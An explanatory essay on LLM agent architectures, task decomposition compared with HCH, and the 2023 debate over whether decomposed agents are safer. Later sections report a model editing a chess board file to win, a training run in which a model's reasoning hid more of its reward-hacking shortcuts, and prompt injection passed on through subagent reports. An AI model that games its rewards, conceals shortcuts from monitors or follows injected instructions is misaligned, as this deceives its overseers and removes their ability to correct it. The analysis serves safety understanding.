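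AutoGPT and BabyAGI both let the model decide how to split a task, as HCH lets Hugh decide, but they handle failure differently. AutoGPT adds the error message to the history, and the model can try something else on the next call. BabyAGI's task-creation call also receives the failed result and can add tasks to deal with it, but neither that call nor the prioritisation call can cancel tasks that the failure has made pointless.

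### Why the early agents got stuck

Users soon found that these agents repeated themselves, lost track of what they had learned and made up work. Chen spent an afternoon with the code of several agents and described two typical cases. One agent tried to open a tweet, received the error "403: Unauthorized" and did not work out that logging in might help. Another, planning a daughter's birthday party, decided to start by reading a nonexistent file called daughter_preferences.txt.

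AutoGPT can get stuck in loops because, after a command fails, the next call gets nearly the same prompt plus an error message, and a model with no better idea will tend to choose the same command. Nothing in the program prevents this. Reflexion, another 2023 agent that Weng discusses, had a rule that treated a run of identical actions with identical results as a failure, and it could then restart the task. In its tests on simulated household chores, such repetition was a more common failure than taking too long.

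The short prompts cause agents to lose results. LangChain's developers had seen agents that plan one step at a time forget their original objective after a few steps, though LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* (2023) called this evidence anecdotal. AutoGPT partly avoids this problem by keeping its goals in the system prompt, but it doesn't keep the reason for the current step there. An agent planning a birthday party can therefore retain that goal but lose the reason it is reading about unicorns.

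Invented subtasks come largely from BabyAGI's prompts. After every result, the program prompts the model for new tasks but never has it check whether the objective has been met. Each round removes one task from the queue, so the queue shrinks only if rounds add fewer than one task on average. In the weather run, each round added five. Later work can also build on a false result, because an invented forecast is recorded in the same form as a real one. Belcic lists this reliance on false results among AutoGPT's faults.

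These reports describe a handful of runs, and none measured how often agents failed. They also can't fully separate failures caused by bad design from those caused by weak models. Chen thought that better models were essential, and Weng observed in June 2023 that models were poor at changing their plans after an unexpected error. A stronger model could break out of a loop or notice that a file doesn't exist, but it couldn't use a result that the program had left out of its prompt.

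Neither program kept its original design for long. In 2024 AutoGPT's developers deleted the unused code for its searchable memory, along with planning modules from what they called a "failed re-arch". Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI that September, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms.

### Plans that don't change

In planner–executor designs, one model call writes the plan and other calls carry out the steps. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest relative of these designs, which does both in one call. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-3 was given 100 school arithmetic problems with the common prompt "Let's think step by step" added to the end, it still made calculation errors in 7, left out steps in 12 and misunderstood 27. To deal with the missing steps, they told the model to devise a plan first and then carry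 it out. A longer version of the prompt also told it to write down the relevant numbers and check its calculations.

Across six sets of maths problems, average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.9% with the plan and to 76.7% with the longer prompt. The plan contributed something, since a prompt that asked for the relevant numbers but no plan did worse than the step-by-step prompt. Wang and colleagues got a much larger gain on one of the six sets by running the longer prompt ten times per problem and taking the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 58.7% to 73.7%. The step-by-step prompt reached 70.7% in the same way, so most of that gain did not depend on planning.

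*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024), a survey of such methods, classes Plan-and-Solve as a single-prompt scheme. A second call only extracts the final number. In HCH terms, this is Hugh working alone with a sheet of scratch paper. He loses no information because he hands nothing over, but his whole problem has to fit on the sheet. He can change the plan after a wrong step only if he notices the mistake himself. The survey contrasts Plan-and-Solve with Least-to-Most Prompting, in which the first call splits the question and later calls answer the parts.

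HuggingGPT spread the work over different models. *HuggingGPT* (2023) describes a system in which ChatGPT plans the work and specialised models from the Hugging Face platform carry it out. Suppose a user asks for a spoken description of a photograph. The system goes through four stages:

1. A planning call writes a list of tasks. Task 0 turns the picture into text, and task 1 turns text into speech. Each entry gives the task's type, its inputs and the earlier tasks on which it depends.
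2. For each task, another call picks a suitable model from a short list.
3. The chosen models run, and the program records their outputs.
4. A last call reads the request, the plan, the choice of models and the outputs, and writes a reply to the user.

The planner writes the list before the text for task 1 exists, so it inserts a tag that means "the output of task 0". Like pointers in strong HCH, the tag lets the planner pass data on without reading it. Unlike BabyAGI, HuggingGPT has a call that combines the results.

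HuggingGPT's planner, however, writes the whole plan before any other model has run, using only the task types on a fixed menu, and can't revise it afterwards. If the picture model mistakes a wolf for a dog, the speech model will read out "dog", and none of the four stages sends the problem back to the planner. Hugh, by contrast, can read the answer to one question before deciding what to ask next. HuggingGPT's specialised models also can't split their tasks, so the tree stays one level deep.

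Nakajima also moved towards a fixed plan. According to E2B, his later BabyCatAGI runs the task-creation call only once. Each task names the earlier tasks it depends on, and the program now fetches their results. It then combines all the results into a summary report. These changes fix the growing queue, the missing results and the missing report, but the program can no longer add tasks when something unexpected turns up.

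LLM+P, another design that Weng describes, leaves all the task decomposition to a conventional planning program. The language model translates the problem into a formal planning language, the program works out the steps, and the model translates them back into English. The method requires a formal description of the subject in advance, which is common in some areas of robotics and rare elsewhere.

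### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft system, sometimes revises its plan, whereas BabyAGI does so after every result and HuggingGPT never does. Its *orchestrator* is a model call that manages the plan, chooses the subtasks, starts other agents on them and combines their results. Of the four agents under it, one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code, and one, an ordinary program without a language model, runs the code.

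The Orchestrator keeps two documents. The *task ledger* lists the facts the Orchestrator has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and its educated guesses, followed by a plan that names an agent for each step. The plan is a hint that agents need not follow exactly. Before every action, the Orchestrator fills in the *progress ledger*, recording whether the team has finished, whether it is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive.

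If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a counter goes up by one. In the experiments, the Orchestrator restarted once the counter passed two. It then considered what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updated the facts and guesses, and wrote a new plan. All the agents also cleared their contexts, which keeps a failed attempt from cluttering later prompts but loses anything an agent has learned that the Orchestrator did not write in the ledger. The Orchestrator still reviews the full transcript before it gives its final answer.

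This design addresses several faults of the 2023 systems. The program now prompts the model to check for loops in every round, and the model can record guesses separately from facts, which is where BabyAGI's imaginary forecast would belong. But the Orchestrator is itself a language model, so the check is only as reliable as its judgement. A confident false answer from one of the agents would look like progress, so the counter would not move.

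The web agent turned each instruction into just one action, such as a click, and sent back a screenshot and a description of the new page. Fourney and colleagues compared this to telephone support, with the Orchestrator as the expert who can't touch the computer. To reduce the back-and-forth, they let the web agent answer a question about a whole document in one step. For the annual reports, the Orchestrator could ask whether a report mentions a lawsuit over AI instead of repeatedly telling the agent to scroll down.

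In November 2024, Magentic-One completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 32.8% in WebArena, which uses imitation websites. It scored 27.7% on AssistantBench, which tests web research. Fourney and colleagues found these results statistically comparable to those of the best systems of the time, some of which specialised in a single test.

Magentic-One's calls form a shallow tree, since each agent reports back to the Orchestrator, but only one agent works at a time. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) built on Magentic-One by running several teams in parallel.

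### Who can change the plan

The designs differ from one another, and from HCH, in who splits the task, what a working call sees and what happens after a failure:

| Design | Shape | Who splits the task | What a working call sees | Can a failed step change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | Chain | Each call picks the next step | Goals, recent history and up to ten memories | Yes, while the failure is still in view |
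| BabyAGI | Queue | A separate call after every result | The objective, one task and names of earlier tasks | It can add tasks but not cancel them |
| Plan-and-Solve | One call | The call that solves the problem | Everything | Only if the model notices the failure as it writes |
| HuggingGPT | Fixed list | One planning call | Its own inputs, including outputs of earlier tasks | No |
| Magentic-One | Tree with one level of agents | The Orchestrator | An instruction and its context since the last new plan | Yes, once the team has stalled three times |
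| HCH | Tree of any depth | Every copy of Hugh | Its own question and the answers to its sub-questions | Yes, the copy that asked can ask something else |

HCH deals with a failure close to where it happens. If one of the 300 reports turns out to be an unreadable scan, the copy in charge of that company can ask for another version or report that there isn't one. The copies working on the other 299 are not told. Unlike models that call themselves, Magentic-One's web agent can't divide up its own task, so the problem goes to the Orchestrator, which holds the only plan. The Orchestrator may reasonably skip the report. But if it keeps trying and the team stalls for the third time, it writes a new plan for the whole job and every agent loses its context.

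## The 2023 dispute over whether decomposed agents are safer

In July 2023, about four months after AutoGPT's release, Christiano argued in a post that agents like it could be an unusually safe way to build capable AI. A team at his Alignment Research Center was testing what language-model agents could do, and the post mainly addressed the fear of some people in AI safety that publishing the results would help others build stronger agents. Christiano answered that stronger agents of this kind might even be good for safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and the two made forecasts that later events have tested.

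### Christiano's reasons

Christiano meant agents built from model calls "that solve human-comprehensible tasks" and that exchange messages people can understand. He contrasted them with systems trained with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on whether the whole task succeeded, without judging each step.

Christiano began with how an agent picks its next step. A model in AutoGPT proposes a step that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so nobody has to turn the goal into a score. End-to-end training does need a score, which for the 300 annual reports might be the number of lawsuits that match an answer key. A capable model might then learn to look for the key instead of reading the reports. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Christiano thought agents might become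 about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. He added that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable.

Another reason was that good scaffolds let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models. This matters for deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Christiano tied that risk to the complexity of what developers optimise end to end. He would worry less about several modest models exchanging messages than about one large model doing the same job internally.

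The notes also mattered to him because people design their format. If training shaped the messages purely for results, two calls could start using phrases that work well on the receiving model but mislead a human reader. This is less likely if a programmer fixes the interface in advance and never trains across it. Readable steps also make it easier to see what the system is doing and why, and people can intervene between calls, as AutoGPT's users already could by refusing a command before the program ran it.

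Christiano saw this as a continuation of his older work. In a footnote, he cited a 2016 proposal in which models trained on human ratings would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting tasks. He also cited an early 2015 post that described language-model agents in essentially the form that now seemed most plausible. He admitted that the footnote was mostly an expression of pride in how well the picture had held up. For about seven years, he had thought the easiest path to safety was to have such agents judge a model's outputs and to train the model on their judgements.

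Companies were spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents. If better scaffolds could add a lot of ability, he also preferred that people find this out early, rather than all at once when the models were stronger. He guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by a day, later progress would be slower by half a day. But he was unsure whether speeding up agents was good on balance, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for safety's sake.

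The first of these reasons depends more on how developers trained the model than on the shape of the call tree. If the model proposes what a thoughtful person would do, the agent is a rough version of HCH. If developers then train that model on results, the user may see the same plan and subtasks, but training now favours steps that raise the score. Christiano acknowledged this limit, writing that understanding agents built from readable parts would be of marginal relevance to systems optimised end to end. His reasoning about single steps also does not resolve Ought's earlier worry that every step can look sensible while the whole goes wrong.

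### Habryka's reply

Habryka thought Christiano was describing a kind of agent that barely existed. He wrote that Auto-GPT "does not actually work" and that splitting a task into parts that people understand improved performance on almost no tasks. He also doubted that the models inside these agents were solving tasks that people could understand. Developers had trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, and he thought the resulting models pursued a messy mixture of aims, including flattering the user.

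Habryka distinguished good prompting from factored cognition, in which a separate process works on a sub-problem and passes its answer back up. He thought that prompting a model to reason step by step clearly helped, but he had been looking for a fair example of factored cognition beating a good prompt. Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example, but wondered whether people built such elaborate scaffolds only because they had no access to the models' training. He suspected that OpenAI, given the same problem, would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding. The commenter expected scaffolds to succeed first on many tasks, because training is expensive and someone can always hack together a program that does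 the job passably.

Voyager shows that the program around a model can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence for HCH's approach, because such a program can help by storing code or checking results without splitting any problem recursively.

Habryka's larger objection was that he expected developers to train agents on complicated, game-like environments until the agents planned internally. He thought RLHF already pushed in this direction by favouring short answers. The resulting systems would still be language-model agents, but he considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it. He suggested that Christiano should endorse only agents that use factored cognition and avoid end-to-end training.

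The two also disagreed about what existing models were doing. Habryka said that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, solved most problems in one go, in a way that seemed alien to him as a programmer. Christiano answered that models do much better when they write out their thoughts, and that this ability came almost entirely from copying how people reason. Christiano thought the disagreement was partly semantic, and revised his post to clarify that he was arguing for a better understanding of agents and their scaffolds.

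### The forecasts

Christiano offered to say whether he agreed with any concrete prediction, and listed some of his own. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. *Context-hiding decomposition* splits a task so that each call receives only its own part, as in HCH.

| Subject | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
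| Reward hacking | Agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious form of it | No separate forecast |
| End-to-end training | At most a marginal difference to performance, probably smaller than that of RLHF | More of it, with a big difference to performance, though he was "not super confident" |
| Immediate answers compared with chain of thought, tools and decomposition | The gap will continue to grow | No forecast on the size of the gap |
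| Context-hiding decomposition | A 50% chance that it obviously improves performance by an amount comparable to chain of thought | The field probably won't move towards factored cognition |
| Readable reasoning | Models trained end to end will still use superficially comprehensible steps, comprehensible subtasks and human interfaces for tools | Chain of thought will become less faithful, and methods internal to the model will take over |
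| Code written for sub-problems | No separate forecast | Less readable after more end-to-end training, though he would not bet on it |

The two sides partly agreed about faithfulness. Christiano also expected that, on questions of any fixed difficulty, chain of thought would become less faithful as models got stronger, because stronger models can answer such questions without the written steps.

### End-to-end training

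Habryka was right about the direction of the field. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, developers have relied heavily on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model tries a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and training makes successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to approve the steps in between. Some companies now specialize in building these practice tasks. One of them, Mechanize, says a task environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to correct one failure seen in a leading model.

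It is less clear whether the method gives models new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. On a mathematics test, the trained model did much better with one attempt, but the base model solved more problems with 256. They proposed that training makes good lines of reasoning more frequent and removes others, including some rare ones that would have worked. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, take a more favourable view, arguing that rewarding correct answers does encourage correct reasoning.

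Even if Yue and colleagues are right, Christiano's forecast of a marginal difference looks wrong. An agent rarely gets 256 attempts at a step, and often has no way to tell which of them succeeded, so its first attempt matters most. Christiano's forecast about the gap between immediate and considered answers was more accurate. Much of the benefit of this training seems to come from models learning to use longer chains of thought well, with a smaller improvement when the length of the answer stays fixed.

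The training has since reached the splitting of tasks itself, as some developers now train orchestrators on whether the whole job succeeded.

### Reward hacking

Serious reward hacking appeared before agents were as useful as people in most jobs. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly. It hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

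The test somewhat overstates the problem, since a model ordered to win an unwinnable game can only cheat or fail. It also shows how a finished model behaves, which is only indirect evidence of what its training rewarded. But a careful human assistant would probably have reported that the game was lost, and Christiano's first reason was that an agent would take the steps such a person would approve.

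His forecast was therefore wrong about the agents that companies went on to build, but his reasoning held up better. He had linked reward hacking to measurable goals, which developers introduced when they began training on checkable results. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever the expected reward exceeds the expected penalty from an imperfect monitor. The problem may be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

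### Readable reasoning

Models still write out reasoning that people can read, as Christiano expected. How much readers can rely on it depends partly on training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked back at a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

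During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

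In a comparable run after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure, rather than reinforcement learning alone, had made the model stop mentioning them. Habryka had expected faithfulness to decline for a different reason, as models became more capable. The result fits Christiano's word "superficially" fairly well, since the reasoning under pressure stayed readable but became less informative.

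Cheng also noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has very strong control over what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for this did not exist yet. A model with such control could, in principle, leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

This weakens Christiano's point about places to intervene. Suppose an agent finds an unreadable scan among the annual reports and enters "no lawsuit" because that passes an automatic check. If the agent mentions the scan in its reasoning, a reader can stop it and find another copy. But if it writes only that the report is done, the reader won't know there is a reason to intervene, even though they still could.

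### Wei Dai's question

Some time after July 2025 (one reply mentions Kimi K2, a model released that month), Wei Dai asked why AI companies were improving models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than iterated amplification. Language models did not seem to Dai to reason well enough for amplification to continue indefinitely, even after training on nearly everything people had written. He asked whether the problem was with the models, with reasoning itself, or with human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked either.

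The first commenter to reply blamed some mixture of these, and thought that the models had a fixable deficiency but that HCH was also limited because thinking can't replace missing evidence. A billion copies of Hugh with last week's measurements can't forecast the weather far ahead, since small errors in the measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. Looking something up or running an experiment also often takes much less effort than working it out. This limits HCH as Christiano first defined it, but it limits agents less because they have tools.

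The same commenter saw some amplification in the new method, because a model takes a long time to work something out and training then teaches it to get there faster. This is close to the cycle Christiano and colleagues described in 2018, except that the extra ability comes from one model reasoning at length and making repeated attempts, rather than from a human directing several copies. Another difference is that iterated amplification relies on the judgement of a person with help, while the newer method relies on a check that a program can run, which a model may learn to satisfy in the wrong way.

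Another participant expected the newer loop to run out eventually. A model searching a very large space of ideas needs some sense of which paths are promising, and the participant thought the internet's checkable mathematics and programming might teach this only up to roughly human level and somewhat beyond. Some readers of Yue and colleagues similarly worried that training does not really amplify anything if it only makes existing abilities more frequent. A further reply to Dai returned to what is lost between copies, noting that someone who thinks about a problem for longer keeps their intuitions about it, but a copy in HCH receives only words.

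None of these replies cited an experiment comparing the two methods, so they are informed guesses about why companies chose as they did. Christiano had suggested a more commercial explanation in 2023, when a commenter asked why he wanted any reinforcement learning if readable reasoning and decomposition were the safe route. He replied that the obvious approach was to use readable reasoning and decomposition to improve performance, then train the model to reproduce the result, which is now called iterated amplification. For the training he favoured process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer rates each action on its merits, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and the reward ignores the results of carrying it out. He considered this about as safe as training a model to imitate the improved answers, and more likely to compete with other methods. But he saw a good chance that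 even this would not be competitive, and that developers would then have to find new techniques or cautiously include results in the reward.

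## Orchestrators and subagents, and what is lost between them (2025–2026)

In 2025 the orchestrator moved from research systems into widely used products. Magentic-One's Orchestrator had run one agent at a time, whereas the newer systems start several subagents at once, each with its own context window, and combine their reports.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic explained how it had built Claude Research, a feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent acts as the orchestrator, and a run goes roughly as follows:

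1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens and the program cuts off anything beyond that, so an unsaved plan could disappear partway through.
2. The lead agent splits the question and writes a brief for each subagent. The brief gives an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
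3. Three to five subagents start work in parallel. Each one searches, considers what is still missing and searches again, often with several tools at once.
4. Each subagent condenses its findings and sends them to the lead agent.
5. The lead agent combines the findings into an answer.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quoted much of this account and wrote that it had ended his scepticism. He had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble when one careful prompt would usually do.

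Anthropic's example was a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched one by one and failed. A multi-agent system found the right answers after its lead agent divided the companies among subagents.

On an internal Anthropic test of research tasks, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic published neither the questions nor the scores behind it. If the scores were percentages, the single agent scored at most about 53%, since a 90.2% gain on anything higher would exceed 100%. Anthropic said such systems do especially well on "breadth-first" questions, which branch into several independent lines of search. The result is therefore good evidence about requests like the one for board members, but weaker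 evidence about tasks whose parts depend on one another.

The gain also required many more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the difference between one agent and several at 3.75 times. Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a public test in which agents look for facts that are hard to find online. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it accounted for 95%. Subagents may therefore help mainly because they let a system read and write far more than one context window can hold. Only a comparison between systems that use the same number of tokens can show whether the splitting itself helps.

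Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and their subagents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic dealt with these faults mostly by rewriting the prompts. Human testers, who were outside the tree, noticed that the agents also chose content farms (websites written to rank highly in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs, and people changed the instructions in response. Comparing the subagents' findings would probably not have exposed this subtler fault, because subagents with the same preference will tend to agree with one another, as copies of Hugh would.

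### One subagent for each annual report

Suppose the analyst puts the question about 300 annual reports to a system of this kind. At about 500 tokens a page, one report comes to 100,000 tokens and the whole set to 30 million. Five subagents would have 60 reports each, thirty times what fits in a window of 200,000 tokens, so they would have to search for likely words and read only the passages around them. With one subagent per report, each can read its report in full:

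- The lead agent saves a plan and sends out 300 briefs: read this report, list any lawsuit over AI with its cost, and answer in one line.
  - Subagent 12 finds a $4 million settlement on page 31 and a description of the dispute on page 12. It returns "one lawsuit, over AI hiring software, $4 million".
  - Subagent 45 finds a similar lawsuit over hiring software, treats it as an employment dispute and returns "none".
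  - The other 298 subagents return a line each.
- The lead agent puts the lines into a table and adds up the costs.

Pages 12 and 31 caused difficulty in weak HCH because different people read them. Here one subagent sees both pages, so it connects them without asking a follow-up question.

The report for company 45 goes wrong at two handoffs. The brief did not define what counted as a lawsuit over AI, and the subagent did not mention in its reply that it had made a judgement about this. The lead agent receives "none", which is also the correct answer for a company with no lawsuits, so it has no reason to ask. It could have requested a note on doubtful cases, but longer replies use up its context window. At 500 tokens each, 300 replies would take up 150,000 of its 200,000 tokens.

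### Context rot and omission

An agent that did the whole job alone would avoid these handoffs but lose information through *context rot*, the fall in a model's accuracy as its context window fills. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source personal agent, attributes context rot to the growing share of useless text. Every step adds a tool's output and some reasoning, most of which soon stops mattering, and the model's attention spreads over all of it. A larger window does not solve the problem, because models with windows of any size also tend to overlook relevant facts in the middle of a long text.

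When the window is nearly full, the program has to remove something. If it cuts the oldest text, it may lose an instruction that still applies and keep a recent error message that no longer matters. The alternative is *compaction*, in which a model replaces the record with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that mistakes in the summary are silent, that later steps build on them, and that nobody can correct them once the original record is gone. If the analyst's first instructions were to exclude legal fees and the summary leaves this out, the agent may include those fees for every company it checks afterwards.

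A fact missed because of context rot is still in the window, where a fresh call or a person could find it, whereas a fact omitted at a handoff never reaches the receiver. A better receiving model might detect the gap and request the fact, but it could not recover it from the message. Compaction is closer to a handoff than to context rot, since the summary is in effect a message from an agent to its own later calls.

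Subagents reduce context rot but add more handoffs. In its documentation for the coding agent Codex, OpenAI recommends using them to reduce context rot. The subagents keep the search results, test logs and failed attempts and return summaries, so the main agent can keep its context window for requirements and decisions.

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much context an orchestrator should pass to its subagents. Their orchestrator, AOrchestra, creates each subagent from an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. They compared three options on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, changing only the context.

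| What the subagent received | Average accuracy as reported | Tasks solved, worked out from the scores by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction alone | 86% | 42 of 50 |
| The instruction and the orchestrator's whole history | 84% | 42 of 50 |
| The instruction and the history the orchestrator selected | 96% | 46 of 50 |

The scores that Ruan and colleagues give for each level of difficulty imply averages of 84%, 84% and 92%, which differ slightly from the averages they report. Selected context scores highest in both sets of averages, though by only a few tasks. Ruan and colleagues attribute the failures without context to missing clues from earlier steps, and the failures with the full history to irrelevant text. That fits both mechanisms, but 50 tasks are too few to show which causes more failures.

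### Cognition's objection

Within days of Anthropic's account, Walden Yan published an argument against such systems called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a later session in which the host compared splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, where a message gets garbled as players whisper it down a line.

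The standard example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple phone game. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. In the version in My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work*, the background looks like Super Mario Bros and the bird does not match it. Each subagent may have followed its brief, but the orchestrator has two pieces that nobody designed to fit together.

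Yan drew two principles from cases like this. The first, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises the post, is that agents should share full traces, meaning the complete record of what they did and decided. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. Whoever writes a brief cannot list all these decisions, because many come up only during the work. Sharing the orchestrator's history does not solve this when subagents work at the same time, because neither the background's style nor the bird's has been chosen when they start. Agents that message one another as they work, which Anthropic now offers as "agent teams", at least have a chance to settle such questions.

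Yan preferred one agent with a single continuous record, and suggested that a separate model compress the history when a task is too long for one context window. Kellogg (2025), in the Bluesky thread *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, argued that a compressing model is already a second agent. Anthropic had described subagents as a way of compressing what they read, so Kellogg saw no real conflict between the two companies. This is a fair reply about lost information, because both designs lose whatever a summary leaves out. It does not answer the point about conflicting decisions, because a model that only summarises the record does not build half of the game.

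LangChain replied that reading tasks are easier to do in parallel than writing tasks, as summarised in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*. Two subagents can look up different companies' board members without affecting each other, but two subagents writing parts of the same program have to make compatible choices.

Later practice largely followed this distinction. OpenAI advises Codex users to start with parallel reading, testing and summarising, and to take more care when several agents edit code at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give a subagent its own copy of the code. This stops agents from overwriting each other's files, but their work can still be mismatched, like the bird and the background. In 2026 Cognition announced that the field had changed in the ten months since Yan's post and that Devin now used a few multi-agent designs. According to eChai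 Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* (2026), Cognition's new rule is that extra agents may research or review as long as only one writes.

Reading and writing tasks are harder to separate than they sound. Searching the annual reports is a reading task, but the subagents still make unstated decisions about what counts as a lawsuit over AI. When those decisions conflict, the table looks tidy but has inconsistent entries, which are harder to spot than a bird in the wrong style.

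### What a subagent receives

By March 2026 Willison (2026) found subagents widely supported in coding agents. Their handoffs follow rules that the makers publish. In Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as it stood in November 2026, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with a fresh context window containing:

- standing instructions for that type of subagent
- the brief, which the calling model writes
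- in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of its code

The subagent does not receive the conversation with the user or the files the main agent has already read, though it can reopen those files. It also has no tool for asking the user questions. The main agent receives a final report, and the subagent's searches and intermediate reasoning stay in a separate record.

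Claude Code has another kind of subagent called a *fork*, which inherits the entire conversation so far. Anthropic recommends it when a subagent would need too much background for a brief to be practical. If the analyst and the main agent had discussed what counts as a lawsuit over AI, a fork would have that discussion, along with any irrelevant material in the conversation. Like an ordinary subagent, a fork returns only its result, which can still omit things the main agent needs.

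The calling model can recover some of what a subagent's report leaves out by resuming the subagent, which keeps its full history. Strong HCH allows the same kind of follow-up through pointers. The lead agent could ask subagent 45 how it had treated hiring software, and the subagent could answer without rereading the report. But the lead agent would need some reason to doubt the answer "none" before it thought to ask.

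A subagent might also repeat harmful instructions in its report, if it read a web page where someone had planted them for AI agents. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions permission settings, and marks what it finds. It also labels the report as coming from a subagent, without the user's authority. HCH faces a related danger from the persuasive false messages that Hubinger worried about. The scan would miss most of those because it looks for particular patterns and doesn't check whether a report is true.

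A tree of agents can go deeper than one layer of subagents only if subagents can start their own. Claude Code did not allow this until mid-2026. claudefa.st's *Nested subagents* dates the change to version 2.1.172 and says that Anthropic's documentation still ruled it out at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a default depth of one layer for Codex, and by September OpenAI no longer listed a depth setting. OpenClaw, a personal agent, lets users cap the depth, and agents at the lowest permitted level lose the tools for starting others.

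| System | Layers below the main agent | How many agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Three by default | 20 by default |
| Codex, May 2026 | One by default | Six by default |
| OpenClaw | Up to a configurable cap | Five active subagents per agent by default |
| The HCH tree for the annual reports | Three | 3,311 people |

Claude Code's default would therefore permit a tree as deep as the one in the HCH example, although only about 20 of its agents could run at a time. The HCH example needed a lowest layer of 3,000 readers because each had time for only 20 pages, but models that can each take in 200 pages would not need that layer. Real trees can stay shallow partly because each agent handles so much.

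The model also has to judge when splitting a task is worthwhile. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. HCH has no such threshold, because consulting another copy of Hugh uses no resources in the thought experiment.

### Trained orchestrators

Anthropic steered its 2025 research system with detailed prompts that, as Epoch AI noted, set the roles of particular subagents and even how many to start. Epoch AI forecast that training would replace such instructions, much as better training had made the prompt "let's think step by step" unnecessary. It expected major announcements within a year or two.

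Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to run what it calls an agent swarm. The orchestrator decides which subagents to create as it works, instead of using a team that people designed beforehand. Research groups have since described two ways of training such an orchestrator.

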